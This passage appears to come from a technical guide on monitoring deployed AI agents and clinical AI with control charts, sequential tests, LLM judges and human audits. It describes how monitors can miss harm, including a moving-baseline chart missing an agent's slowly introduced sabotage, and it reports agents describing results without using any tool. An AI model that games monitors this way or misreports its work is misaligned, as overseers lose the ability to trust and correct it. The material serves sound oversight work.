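A control chart compares this week's result with past results, so it works only if the past pattern would have continued had nothing gone wrong. A reliable baseline for the return rate takes 20 to 30 weeks of data. If the company releases a new version of the agent every two weeks, that baseline will be an average of 10 to 15 versions, most of them retired.

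The agent can also change without the company's knowledge if the company rents the underlying language model from a provider. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints (access points to hosted models) every hour for more than four months, by sending each model a single letter and recording the probabilities it gave to possible next pieces of text. The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

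The average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a company has about a one in three chance of an unannounced change during a 25-week baseline. The check costs about 14 cents a year, so the company could run it to learn when its baseline is out of date, if it can get these probabilities from its model. Changes can also overlap, like the three described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which affected different users at different times.

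An obvious remedy is to set the limits from a moving baseline, such as the most recent 20 weeks. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tried this on simulated groups of AI agents that learn from each other. A fixed baseline repeatedly set off alarms about ordinary learning. A moving baseline avoided these alarms but missed an agent that introduced its sabotage slowly enough. They conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

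The customer-service company would have the same problem. If its return rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would pass 13% within a year. But each week's rate would be only about one point above the average of the previous 20 weeks, and the limits would be at least 3.6 points from that average. A chart with the original limits would almost certainly have given an alarm by then.

A better repair is to run an old version alongside the new one, as in a randomized rollout. Software engineers do something similar when they test new code on a small share of traffic. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* advises them to compare the new version with a fresh copy of the old one, started at the same time and given the same amount and type of traffic. Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* explains that a fresh copy minimizes startup effects, which would otherwise look like effects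 of the new code. To catch slow drift, or small harms that accumulate across launches, the company also has to keep one old version running for months.

If a small company sends a tenth of its 500 weekly conversations to the old version, the three-sigma limits for the difference between versions are about 12 points on either side of zero, so the company has to combine many weeks of data to detect a moderate harm. The old version may also quote an outdated returns policy. And if the provider changes a model that both versions use, both may get worse together, and the comparison won't show it.

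### Customers who change

Suppose half of the conversations are about deliveries, where 13% of customers return, and half are about accounts, where 3% do. The overall rate is 8%. If a busy season raises the share of delivery questions to 70%, the overall rate rises to 10%, even though the agent handles both kinds as well as before.

Surgeons have the same problem when they start treating sicker patients. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes that an ordinary CUSUM chart may then signal a change in the patients rather than in the surgery. Risk adjustment deals with this by comparing results with the rate expected for each case, as the FAMOS study did for medical scans. In the busy season, the company would expect 350 × 0.13 + 150 × 0.03 = 50 returns a week, so 50 returns would be no reason for alarm.

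The simplest way to use these expectations is to plot the running difference between observed and expected events. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, consider such a plot intuitive for surgeons without statistical training. But Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, found in simulations that a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart detects changes in the rate of adverse events much better than a widely used plot of this kind. They recommend that anyone who prefers the plot also run the CUSUM in the background.

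Risk adjustment can also hide harm. If the agent's muddled answers turn account questions into delivery problems, the expected number of returns goes up, so the adjusted chart doesn't show the damage. The company should adjust only for facts the agent could not have influenced, such as the customer's first message. The expected rates also come from past data, so they go out of date like any other baseline.

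### A fault that affects only a few customers

A p-chart pools all conversations. Suppose a tool update makes the agent give wrong instructions about gift cards, which come up in 2% of conversations, or about ten a week. The return rate among these customers jumps from 8% to 40%, but the overall rate rises only to 8.6%. The weekly chart would take about 118 weeks on average to raise an alarm. A chart of gift card conversations alone would take less than two weeks, since four returning customers out of ten would exceed its limit.

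The company would have to know that gift cards were worth charting. If it didn't, it could divide its traffic into 50 topics of about ten conversations each and chart them all. With three-sigma limits, the 50 charts together would give a false alarm about every four weeks. Requiring five returning customers for an alarm instead of four would reduce false alarms to one every 35 weeks, and the gift card fault would still take only about three weeks to find.

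Charting each topic separately works well here because the fault is large within its topic. It works less well when a fault is spread across topics. Suppose the agent instead fails customers who use an old version of the app, and those customers ask about every topic equally often. Each of the 50 charts then has to detect a rise from 8% to 8.6% using only ten conversations a week.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested pooled and separate monitoring on AI assistants' answers that a language model acting as judge had scored on several criteria. Li made the answers worse on one criterion in one topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of the fault, even when the judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate tests for each topic and criterion could detect it with the same amount of scoring.

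Reading conversations can help when nobody knows which slice to chart. In the gift card example, about four of the 43 customers who return each week would have a gift card problem, compared with fewer than one in a normal week. A staff member who reads all 43 conversations may well notice this, especially after a second week.

### Copies that make the same mistake

The p-chart's formula assumes that one customer's return is unrelated to whether the next customer will return. This is more reasonable for a team of 20 people than for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. If one person misunderstands the returns policy, only that person's customers are affected. If the policy changes on Monday and nobody updates the agent's instructions, every customer who asks about it that week may get the same wrong answer.

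The usual measure of this dependence is the correlation ρ between two conversations in the same week. If ρ is the same for every pair, n conversations carry as much information about the return rate as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, 500 conversations carry the information of about 83. The table shows what happens to a chart whose limits ignore the correlation.

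| Correlation within a week | Independent conversations that 500 are worth | Average weeks between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 370 |
| 0.001 | 334 | 70 |
| 0.005 | 143 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 4.5 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.01, the underlying return rate in a given week typically differs from its average by 2.7 percentage points. Collecting more conversations in the same week helps little, because even a million of them would give less information than 100 independent ones. Collecting data over more weeks helps, as long as the shared causes differ from week to week.

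The company can widen the limits to allow for the correlation. With a correlation of 0.01, the upper limit would rise from 11.6% to 16.9%, and a rise in the return rate to 12% would take about 12 weeks to detect instead of two. The company could also count distinct mistakes by grouping returning customers by what went wrong, so that 30 people who were misled about the returns policy count as one mistake. That number is closer to a count of independent events, but it doesn't show how many people each mistake affects, so the company needs the return rate as well.

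Mistakes also last from week to week until somebody corrects them, so neighboring weeks resemble each other. This can set off rules such as eight points on one side of the center line. Feng and colleagues suggest first modeling known sources of variation, such as the seasons, and then charting the remainder. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests looking for changes in how a model's interactions depend on earlier ones. Adjusting for harmless patterns, such as busy Mondays, is sensible. But if last week's returns help to predict this week's, a persistent mistake soon becomes part of the prediction, and the chart stops flagging it.

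### When there is too much data

Control charts can also fail for a company with a million conversations a day. At that volume, the formula puts the limits only 0.08 percentage points on either side of the 8% return rate. But the return rate also varies from day to day for ordinary reasons, such as the weather or late deliveries. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chart will give an alarm on about 87% of days.

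This is the same problem as the correlation within a week, because a shared cause makes a day's outcomes rise or fall together. At a million conversations a day, a correlation of 0.0003 between the day's outcomes is enough to cause this problem.

The model itself may add to the variation. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) tested a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in the model's average score, with a combined swing of about 14 points out of 100 from highest to lowest. Providers may cause these rhythms by economizing on computing when their servers are busy. However, the study covers only one model and one problem, and some of the rhythms could be due to chance because the analysis searched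 many frequencies.

David Laney's p′-chart (pronounced "p-prime") widens the limits to match the variation that actually occurs. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives the method. For each day i, the company starts with the p-chart's usual standard deviation, σᵢ, which reflects sampling alone. It then expresses the distance between the day's return rate, pᵢ, and the average rate, p̄, in these units:

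zᵢ = (pᵢ − p̄)/σᵢ

If sampling were the only source of variation, z would differ between one day and the next by 1.128 on average. Dividing the actual average difference by 1.128 therefore shows how many times larger the real variation is. This ratio is called σ_z, and the new limits are

p̄ ± 3σᵢσ_z

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* illustrates the chart with 20 weeks of data on emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service. The departments had about 280,000 attendances a week and saw an average of 95.3% of patients within four hours. An ordinary p-chart has limits 0.12 percentage points on either side of this average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. For these data σ_z is 10.6, which widens the limits to 1.3 points on either side, and all 20 weeks fall inside.

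For the company with a million conversations a day, σ_z would be about 18, and the limits would be 1.5 points on either side. Those limits would stop the constant false alarms, but a true rise of half a point, or 5,000 more returning customers a day, would take about 44 days to detect. A CUSUM chart that uses the same estimate of daily variation would take about ten days. Running an old version in parallel for a tenth of the customers would almost certainly reveal a half-point difference on the first day, because the weather and late deliveries affect both versions about equally.

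A p′-chart treats the variation during the baseline as ordinary. If a series of faulty releases made the return rate jump around in that period, the chart will not flag later jumps of the same size. Its limits can also be too narrow when the rate drifts slowly, because neighboring days then differ little. In *The I′-chart*, Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026) describe a related chart whose limits match Laney's for proportions. They warn that it is poorly suited to measurements with strong seasonal patterns or autocorrelation, and that its limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points.

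### Harms that happen once

A chart of returning customers is useful because the company can tolerate some customers coming back. Forty come back in a normal week, and a few more can reveal a problem while the total harm is still small. A chart of how often the agent deletes the company's order database can't give this early warning, because the first deletion is already a catastrophe.

Suppose the agent makes such a deletion once in 100,000 conversations. At 500 conversations a week, that is about once every four years. If a new version makes it ten times as likely, the company will still wait about 20 weeks on average for the first deletion. Charts for rare events can't help before then because there is nothing to plot.

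For harms like this, the company should rely on prevention. It can remove the agent's permission to delete records or require a person to approve each deletion, and then chart the attempts that this safeguard blocks. If it normally blocks ten attempts a week and a new version doubles that number, a three-sigma chart will signal the change after about two weeks, before the company has lost any data.

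Blocked attempts are a good warning only if they have the same cause as the event the company fears. An agent might delete the database through a command that the safeguard doesn't recognize, and the chart would show nothing unusual. Every serious near miss is therefore worth investigating individually, even if the weekly total hasn't crossed a limit.

### Checking all the time

A three-sigma chart with weekly points gives a false alarm about once every seven years, but a dashboard that adds an independent point every minute gives one about every six hours.

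Ordinary significance tests are worse for this purpose. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the company looks once, at a time it chose in advance. Each further look adds another chance of a false alarm. Li repeated a 5% test after each new observation in streams of 1,200 items in which nothing changed. The test gave a false alarm in 75% of the streams on one dataset and 67% on another.

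Some sequential tests stay valid however often anyone checks them. The idea is easiest to understand as a bet. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that its return rate is 8%. If it wants to detect a rise to 12%, it multiplies its money by 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 each time a customer returns, and by 0.88/0.92 ≈ 0.957 each time one doesn't. If the true rate is 8%, the average multiplier is

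0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 ≈ 1,

so the company can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it will ever reach $20 to one in 20. The company can raise the alarm at $20 and check after every conversation, and its chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test is still at most 5%. If the true rate is 12% from the start, the money grows by about 1% per conversation and typically reaches $20 within a week.

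The test is much slower if the agent gets worse later. During ten weeks at 8%, the dollar shrinks to almost nothing, and after a rise to 12% it would take more than nine weeks to reach $20. Monitors can avoid this by regularly starting new bets. But each new bet could raise a false alarm, so one will eventually occur, and the guarantee then limits only how often false alarms happen.

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied both kinds of test to models that predict which US homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance, but the model may still predict which loans they will repay as well as before. One test therefore takes each month's number of early repayments as given. If 300 of 20,000 loans were repaid, it checks only whether those 300 were concentrated among high-scoring loans as strongly as before. A separate test tracks the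 number of repayments.

On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the test of the number gave an alarm in January 2018 for both a model that Xu retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The one-time test for a large loss in how strongly scores predicted repayment never gave an alarm for either model. The restarted test, which looks for any change in that relationship, detected a decline for the frozen model in April 2018. This is unlikely to be a false alarm, since the test gave one in only about 2% of simulations of this period without a change. Because the data was historical, the study can't show whether a bank would have made better decisions with the tests.

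Li used a betting-based test to check whether an LLM judge had itself changed. Li set aside 200 answers with human ratings and had the current judge score one of them again after every five new items. The agent can't affect these old answers, so a change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. After the judge was switched to a different Gemini model, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other, with false alarms in about 3% of unchanged streams. With only 50 old answers, scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in four of 60 runs on each dataset.

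Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated looks, but they don't make correlated conversations independent. If the company bets on every conversation, a day of late deliveries counts as many separate pieces of evidence against the agent. It can instead bet once a day on that day's return rate x, multiplying its money by 1 + λ(x − 0.08), where λ is a positive number up to 12.5 that it chooses beforehand. If the expected rate is 8%, the multiplier averages one, however strongly the day's conversations are correlated.

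With enough data, such a test will also detect a rise from 8% to 8.1%, which may not matter. The company can avoid this by betting against the highest rate it would tolerate, such as 10%, instead of the baseline. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds such a tolerance into an alarm that stays valid under constant checking. The method combines a small number of known outcomes with a larger number of predicted ones, so the company would not have to wait to learn every customer's outcome.

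## When the AI system changes the data used to judge it

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days, and it flags 100 patients whose true risk is 40%. Their doctors arrange follow-up appointments, which halve the risk, so 20 of the patients return instead of 40. The model's warnings now appear right only 20% of the time, although it estimated every patient's risk correctly. This is performativity, the effect of a deployed system's outputs on the data that people later use to judge it.

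A control chart of the model's accuracy would make this success look like decay. If the baseline is 40%, measured in a trial period when doctors did not see the predictions, the lower three-sigma limit for 100 patients is about 25%. The first month of follow-up has about a nine in ten chance of setting off an alarm. Feng and colleagues point out in their paper on quality improvement for clinical AI that the more effective such a system is, the faster it will appear to degrade.

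The hospital can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose it records its baseline after deployment, when 20% of flagged patients are readmitted, and later cancels the appointments to save money. The rate then goes back to 40%, and the model seems to have become twice as accurate. A separate chart of the readmission rate would show the harm, because fewer readmissions are good whatever the model predicted, but it wouldn't show whether the model flags the right patients.

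Some predictions make themselves come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient will probably die. If doctors respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the death counts as a correct prediction and improves the model's measured accuracy. A team that doesn't know whether predictions affect outcomes can run an experiment to find out. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes such a test and a version that a team can repeat, since the answer may change over time.

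### Three criteria and two sources of data

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied how to monitor a readmission model. Their model predicts two risks for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without. The hospital can check only one of them, because each patient either gets the appointment or doesn't. They compared three criteria for an acceptable model:

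- Its positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average.
- They are also right often enough within each of several groups of patients chosen in advance.
- It is not overconfident about any kind of patient, which means that its predicted risk is never more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance.

A hospital can check each criterion with either ordinary records, in which doctors choose who gets an appointment, or data from patients it randomly assigns to follow-up, for a total of six procedures.

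The first two criteria require a correction for who gets treated. If 90% of one kind of patient get an appointment, each of those who don't counts ten times, to stand in for the rest. With random assignment, the hospital knows these percentages. With ordinary records, it has to estimate them during a preliminary phase and assume that doctors had no unrecorded reasons for their choices. The correction also fails if every patient of some kind gets an appointment, which becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate. The third criterion doesn't need this correction, because it compares each outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient received, but with ordinary records it still needs the assumption about unrecorded reasons.

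The simulation used CUSUM charts, with limits meant to keep the chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients to 10%. A naive chart that ignores doctors' choices can have a higher chance of a false alarm, because deployment lowers the apparent accuracy. The true risks changed after patient 500, and twelve scenarios varied the size of the change, which patients it affected, and whether it affected outcomes with or without follow-up.

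The naive chart detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, but only because apparent accuracy had already dropped before anything went wrong. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Of the corrected charts, those for overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the change, usually by a wider margin when the change was small or affected few patients. Neither of the other two criteria was always better.

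Randomizing follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without follow-up, because doctors had left most patients in that group and randomizing moved some of them out. It made little difference for the overconfidence criterion.

Withholding treatment can also harm patients. In the opening example, withholding follow-up from ten of the 100 flagged patients would cause two extra readmissions on average, and ten patients are too few to tell a risk of 40% from one of 25%. With 100 untreated patients, the hospital could estimate the risk to within about ten percentage points, but this would cause 20 extra readmissions on average. A hospital can reduce this harm by making the recommended treatment more likely but not certain, as the simulation did.

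Feng and colleagues thought it reasonable to use the overconfidence criterion with ordinary records for this model. The hospital may have to recalibrate the model first, because otherwise an alarm could reflect an error that was there from the start. The hospital also can't verify from its records that doctors had no unrecorded reasons.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

An earlier method doesn't need to estimate doctors' choices. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, monitored only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment had changed their outcomes. Most of these patients are low-risk, so the model's overall accuracy among them would be misleading. The method instead checks whether outcomes have changed among patients with the same predicted risk.

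This works under either of two assumptions. One is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, the doctor's choice is unrelated to how the patient would do without treatment. The other is that doctors may pick out sicker patients for unrecorded reasons, but the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose that 40% of all patients with a certain prediction would be readmitted without treatment, but the rate is only 35% among the patients doctors leave untreated. If the true risk rises to 50% and the five-point gap stays the same, the untreated group's rate rises to 45%, so the chart still shows the full ten-point increase.

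The method is weakest when doctors follow the model too closely. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, the method took much longer to detect the change, because few of those patients were left untreated. When the risk changed just as much among low-risk patients, how closely doctors followed the model made little difference to the detection time.

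Feng and colleagues also applied the method to past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart gave an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The hospital had changed its anti-nausea treatment, the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, and the virus may have affected patients' health. The chart could not separate these causes. A version of the model that kept retraining on new patients gave no alarm, though its monitoring only began in October 2020. Retraining can prevent an alarm by repairing the model before there is enough evidence to trigger one. This is good as long as the team keeps the data for retraining and monitoring separate.

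### Outcomes that come late or never

Both methods assume that outcomes arrive promptly, but the customer-service company has to wait seven days to learn whether a customer returns. If conversations are spread evenly over the week, and returns are spread evenly over the seven days after each conversation, only half of the returns have happened by the end of the week. A true return rate of 16% then looks like the normal 8%. The company can leave unfinished weeks off the chart, or compare them with earlier weeks as they stood the same number of days after they began.

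The company can also use the two-day return rate as an early warning. Feng and colleagues note that such a measure does not have to meet the formal standards for early outcomes in studies of treatments, because a false alarm does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a treatment. But the agent can affect when customers return. If a new version tells people to allow ten days for a refund, those whose refund never arrives will come back after the seven-day window, so both the two-day and seven-day figures will improve. Counting returns within 30 days, even if only once a quarter, would reveal this.

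Other outcomes never appear in the data. Medical researchers call one form of this problem verification bias. Patients who test negative for a disease often don't get the biopsy that would show whether the test was wrong, so the test looks better than it is. Similarly, the company never learns about customers who give up with their problem unsolved.

A company can phone a random sample of customers who didn't return. Suppose staff call 100 of them, 50 answer, and five of those still have the problem. The share of the 100 who still have the problem could be anywhere from 5%, if none of the people who didn't answer have it, to 55%, if all of them do. Calling another 100 people would not narrow this range if half of them didn't answer either, so it is better to keep trying the 50 who didn't answer.

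### A monitor that withheld the wrong answers

A safeguard can also leave outcomes missing by blocking an agent's answers before anyone receives them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor on agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The monitor withheld an answer after the agent's second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. It ran without a language model and took about seven millionths of a second per task.

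On 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the monitor withheld a third of the answers and reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. Because a withheld answer doesn't count as wrong, withholding a third of the answers at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%. Only about four of the 23 points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

Even those four points depended on a crude text comparison to decide which answers were wrong. Gurram rechecked 475 of the tasks against the results the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of them. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those 186 wrong. Withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 errors, because the agent got 70% of all tasks wrong. The agent completed 41 tasks correctly with the monitor, compared with 144 without it.

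Some of this difference may be chance, since two identical runs differ on about 15% of tasks. The study also used simple simulated tools and an unusual setup that caused many tool errors. Still, drawing on the study, a company can check whether any safeguard of this kind does better than withholding answers at random, and how many correct answers it blocks.

### The LLM judge as a measuring instrument

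When outcomes are late or missing, a company can have an LLM judge read every conversation and flag the harmful ones, which produces a figure the same day. But that figure reflects the judge's errors as well as the agent's.

Gurram shows that LLM judges can miss a large rise in errors. In one experiment, Gurram secretly altered the agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester. The error rate, measured against the correct tool results, rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three LLM judges scored the same 1,085 pairs of runs and found a rise of only 2.5 points. The judges had a description of each task but not the correct answer, so they often couldn't determine whether a plausible temperature was for the right city.

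Suppose that 2% of the company's conversations are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the harmful conversations, and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The share it flags is

0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%.

Three quarters of these flags are wrong because harmless conversations are much more common than harmful ones. The table shows what happens if the harm doubles, or if the judge's specificity drops slightly while the agent stays the same.

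| Situation | True harm | Judge's specificity | Share flagged | Estimate corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2% | 95% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| Harm doubles | 4% | 95% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Judge changes | 2% | 93% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

A two-point drop in the judge's specificity raises the measured rate of harm more than a doubling of the actual harm does. A rise in specificity could hide a real increase.

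The last column uses a standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. People label a set of conversations that the judge has also scored, and the company uses them to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The corrected estimate of harm is

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction recovers the true rate in the first two rows. In the third, the company still uses the old specificity, so the corrected rate wrongly shows harm more than doubling.

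The correction also requires many labels when harm is rare. If the company estimates specificity from 200 harmless conversations, the typical error is about 1.5 percentage points, which becomes an error of two points in the estimated rate of harm, as large as the rate itself. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates are also unstable when the judge is weak.

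That paper also cautions against using one set of labels to correct the scores of several models. If the new version of the agent writes in a style that the judge wrongly flags more often, a randomized rollout will appear to show more harm from the new version even if it causes no more than the old one. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the judge's error differs between the two groups. The company needs labeled conversations from both versions.

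### What changes when the judge is updated

The simplest precaution is to keep using the same version of the judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends recording the provider, version and settings and, whenever any of these changes, rescoring a fixed set of labeled examples.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, showed why this matters by having old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. Each update went wrong differently:

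- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. A team can partly repair a general shift like this by adjusting the scores.
- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The average barely moved, so a chart of average scores would have looked normal. No single adjustment can fix this, and the team has to score its old cases again.
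- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones. A team should not use such a judge for this task.

The Mistral result is especially dangerous for a control chart, because a judge that gives nearly every conversation the same score will keep the chart steady whatever the agent does.

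Scores also shift between versions of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the larger set of proposals, and the two versions put a third of those proposals on opposite sides of the cutoff. Adjusting the scores reduced this to 19%. Zhang and Yang suggest a check of about 200 judge calls before switching versions to identify the kind of failure. They tested the check on only two later pairs of models, so its thresholds are provisional.

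If the provider can change the judge without notice, the company has to keep checking it. Li's method regularly rescores old human-rated answers and includes a rule for deciding whether the agent or the judge caused an alarm. After an alarm about the agent, the method waits for a set number of further items. If the old answers also set off an alarm by then, the rule attributes the first alarm to the judge, and otherwise to the agent. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the rule with a wait of 300 items correctly identified the judge as the cause in 57 of 60 runs on one dataset and all 60 on the other. But the rule only works if the old answers reveal the change before the wait ends. Another test simulated a change in the judge, with a wait of 50 items and only 50 old answers, which were rescored less often. The rule wrongly identified the agent as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on one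 dataset and 58 of 60 on the other.

### Auditing a random sample by hand

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the conversations change. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 4% of harmless delivery questions and 10% of harmless refund questions. If refunds grow from a sixth of the harmless conversations to half, its specificity falls from 95% to 93%. Rescoring old examples will not reveal this, because the judge scores them as before. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* therefore recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases, including some the judge accepted and some it rejected.

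Netflix uses human ratings to check the AI judges that screen its AI-written explanations of why it recommends a show. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people rated about 300 new explanations a week during online tests, and Netflix retuned the judges if their agreement with the human ratings fell too far. The judges also sent failed explanations back for up to three revisions, and Netflix dropped those that still failed. The human ratings could show how many bad explanations got through, which the judges' own scores could not, because every explanation that reached users had passed.

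To estimate a 2% harm rate to within half a point, the customer-service company would need to read a purely random sample of about 3,000 conversations. It can get the same precision from 1,300 by taking separate random samples of about 400 conversations the judge flagged and 900 it didn't, then weighting each group by its share of the total. This estimate doesn't depend on the judge's past accuracy, because people have checked both groups. But at 500 conversations a week, it takes about 12 weeks to collect 400 flagged ones, so the audit is slower than the chart it checks.

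Human reviewers make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that their errors carry over into the judge's estimated accuracy. If only 2% of conversations are harmful and a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, about a third of the conversations marked as harmful will be harmless.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't rule this out. In Gurram's study, three people labeled 100 runs and agreed unanimously on 91, but they had only the same task descriptions as the LLM judges. Their majority verdict differed from the automatic check in 18 cases. The tools' correct results supported the automatic check in 16 of those cases and the people in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without using any tool. If the company's agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the reviewer should look for the refund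 in the payment system.

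## Side effects measured in clinics, software teams and customer service

Hospitals have bought AI scribes to reduce the time doctors spend on paperwork. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor should correct before signing. The usual target metric is the time doctors spend on notes. Researchers have looked for side effects including errors in the medical record, longer notes and higher bills.

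### How much time scribes save

In a UCLA trial described in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to no scribe. Over two months, Nabla reduced time on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. The two scribes' confidence intervals overlap widely, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla is better. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it cut note time for them by roughly a third.

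A second randomized trial, at the University of Wisconsin's health system, gave an AI scribe to 66 practitioners in three waves, with the starting order randomized. Time on notes fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work outside office hours appeared to fall by half an hour a day, but Afshar and Baumann (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that adjusting the usage data had created some false extreme values. Without the highest 3% of daily figures, the reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

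A much larger, non-randomized study compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who didn't, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*. The saving was 13 to 16 minutes per eight hours, and after-hours work did not change significantly. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) notes that the study did not assess note quality or patient outcomes. Software logs make it easy to measure time for thousands of clinicians, but checking a note requires knowing what was said during the visit.

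Measuring only time on notes can also understate the benefits. DAX users at UCLA reported a lower workload and less exhaustion than the control group, although they saved almost no time. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for the tool may have influenced their answers. But they may also find it less tiring to correct a draft than to write one, even when it takes as long.

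Early results can be misleading. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a program in which 66 of 181 eligible primary care clinicians volunteered to use an AI scribe. On day 10, their after-hours work was 32.1% above its earlier level, but by day 50 it was 41.7% below. Managers using after-hours work as a guardrail in a two-week rollout would probably have rejected the scribe because of an increase that disappeared as clinicians learned to use it. The program had no randomized control group, so other changes may have contributed to the later improvement.

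### Errors in the drafts

The UCLA researchers asked physicians how often the scribes made clinically significant mistakes. The average answer was "occasionally", at 2.7 out of 5 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla. These answers depend on physicians noticing the mistakes, and they don't show whether the physicians' own notes would have contained fewer. The trial also recorded one mild adverse event.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a more detailed check at UC Davis Health. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They also rated the harm each error could cause if left uncorrected.

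| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it posed a serious or imminent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Invented information (hallucination) | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Wrongly included or misattributed information | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Omissions were the most common error, but inventions were about twice as likely to be dangerous. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one serious error, and some contained more than one. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had a serious error. This estimate is rough because the physicians were volunteers and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to.

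These figures describe a scribe's drafts, but a hospital also needs to know how those drafts compare with what doctors write. Two studies compared them and reached opposite conclusions.

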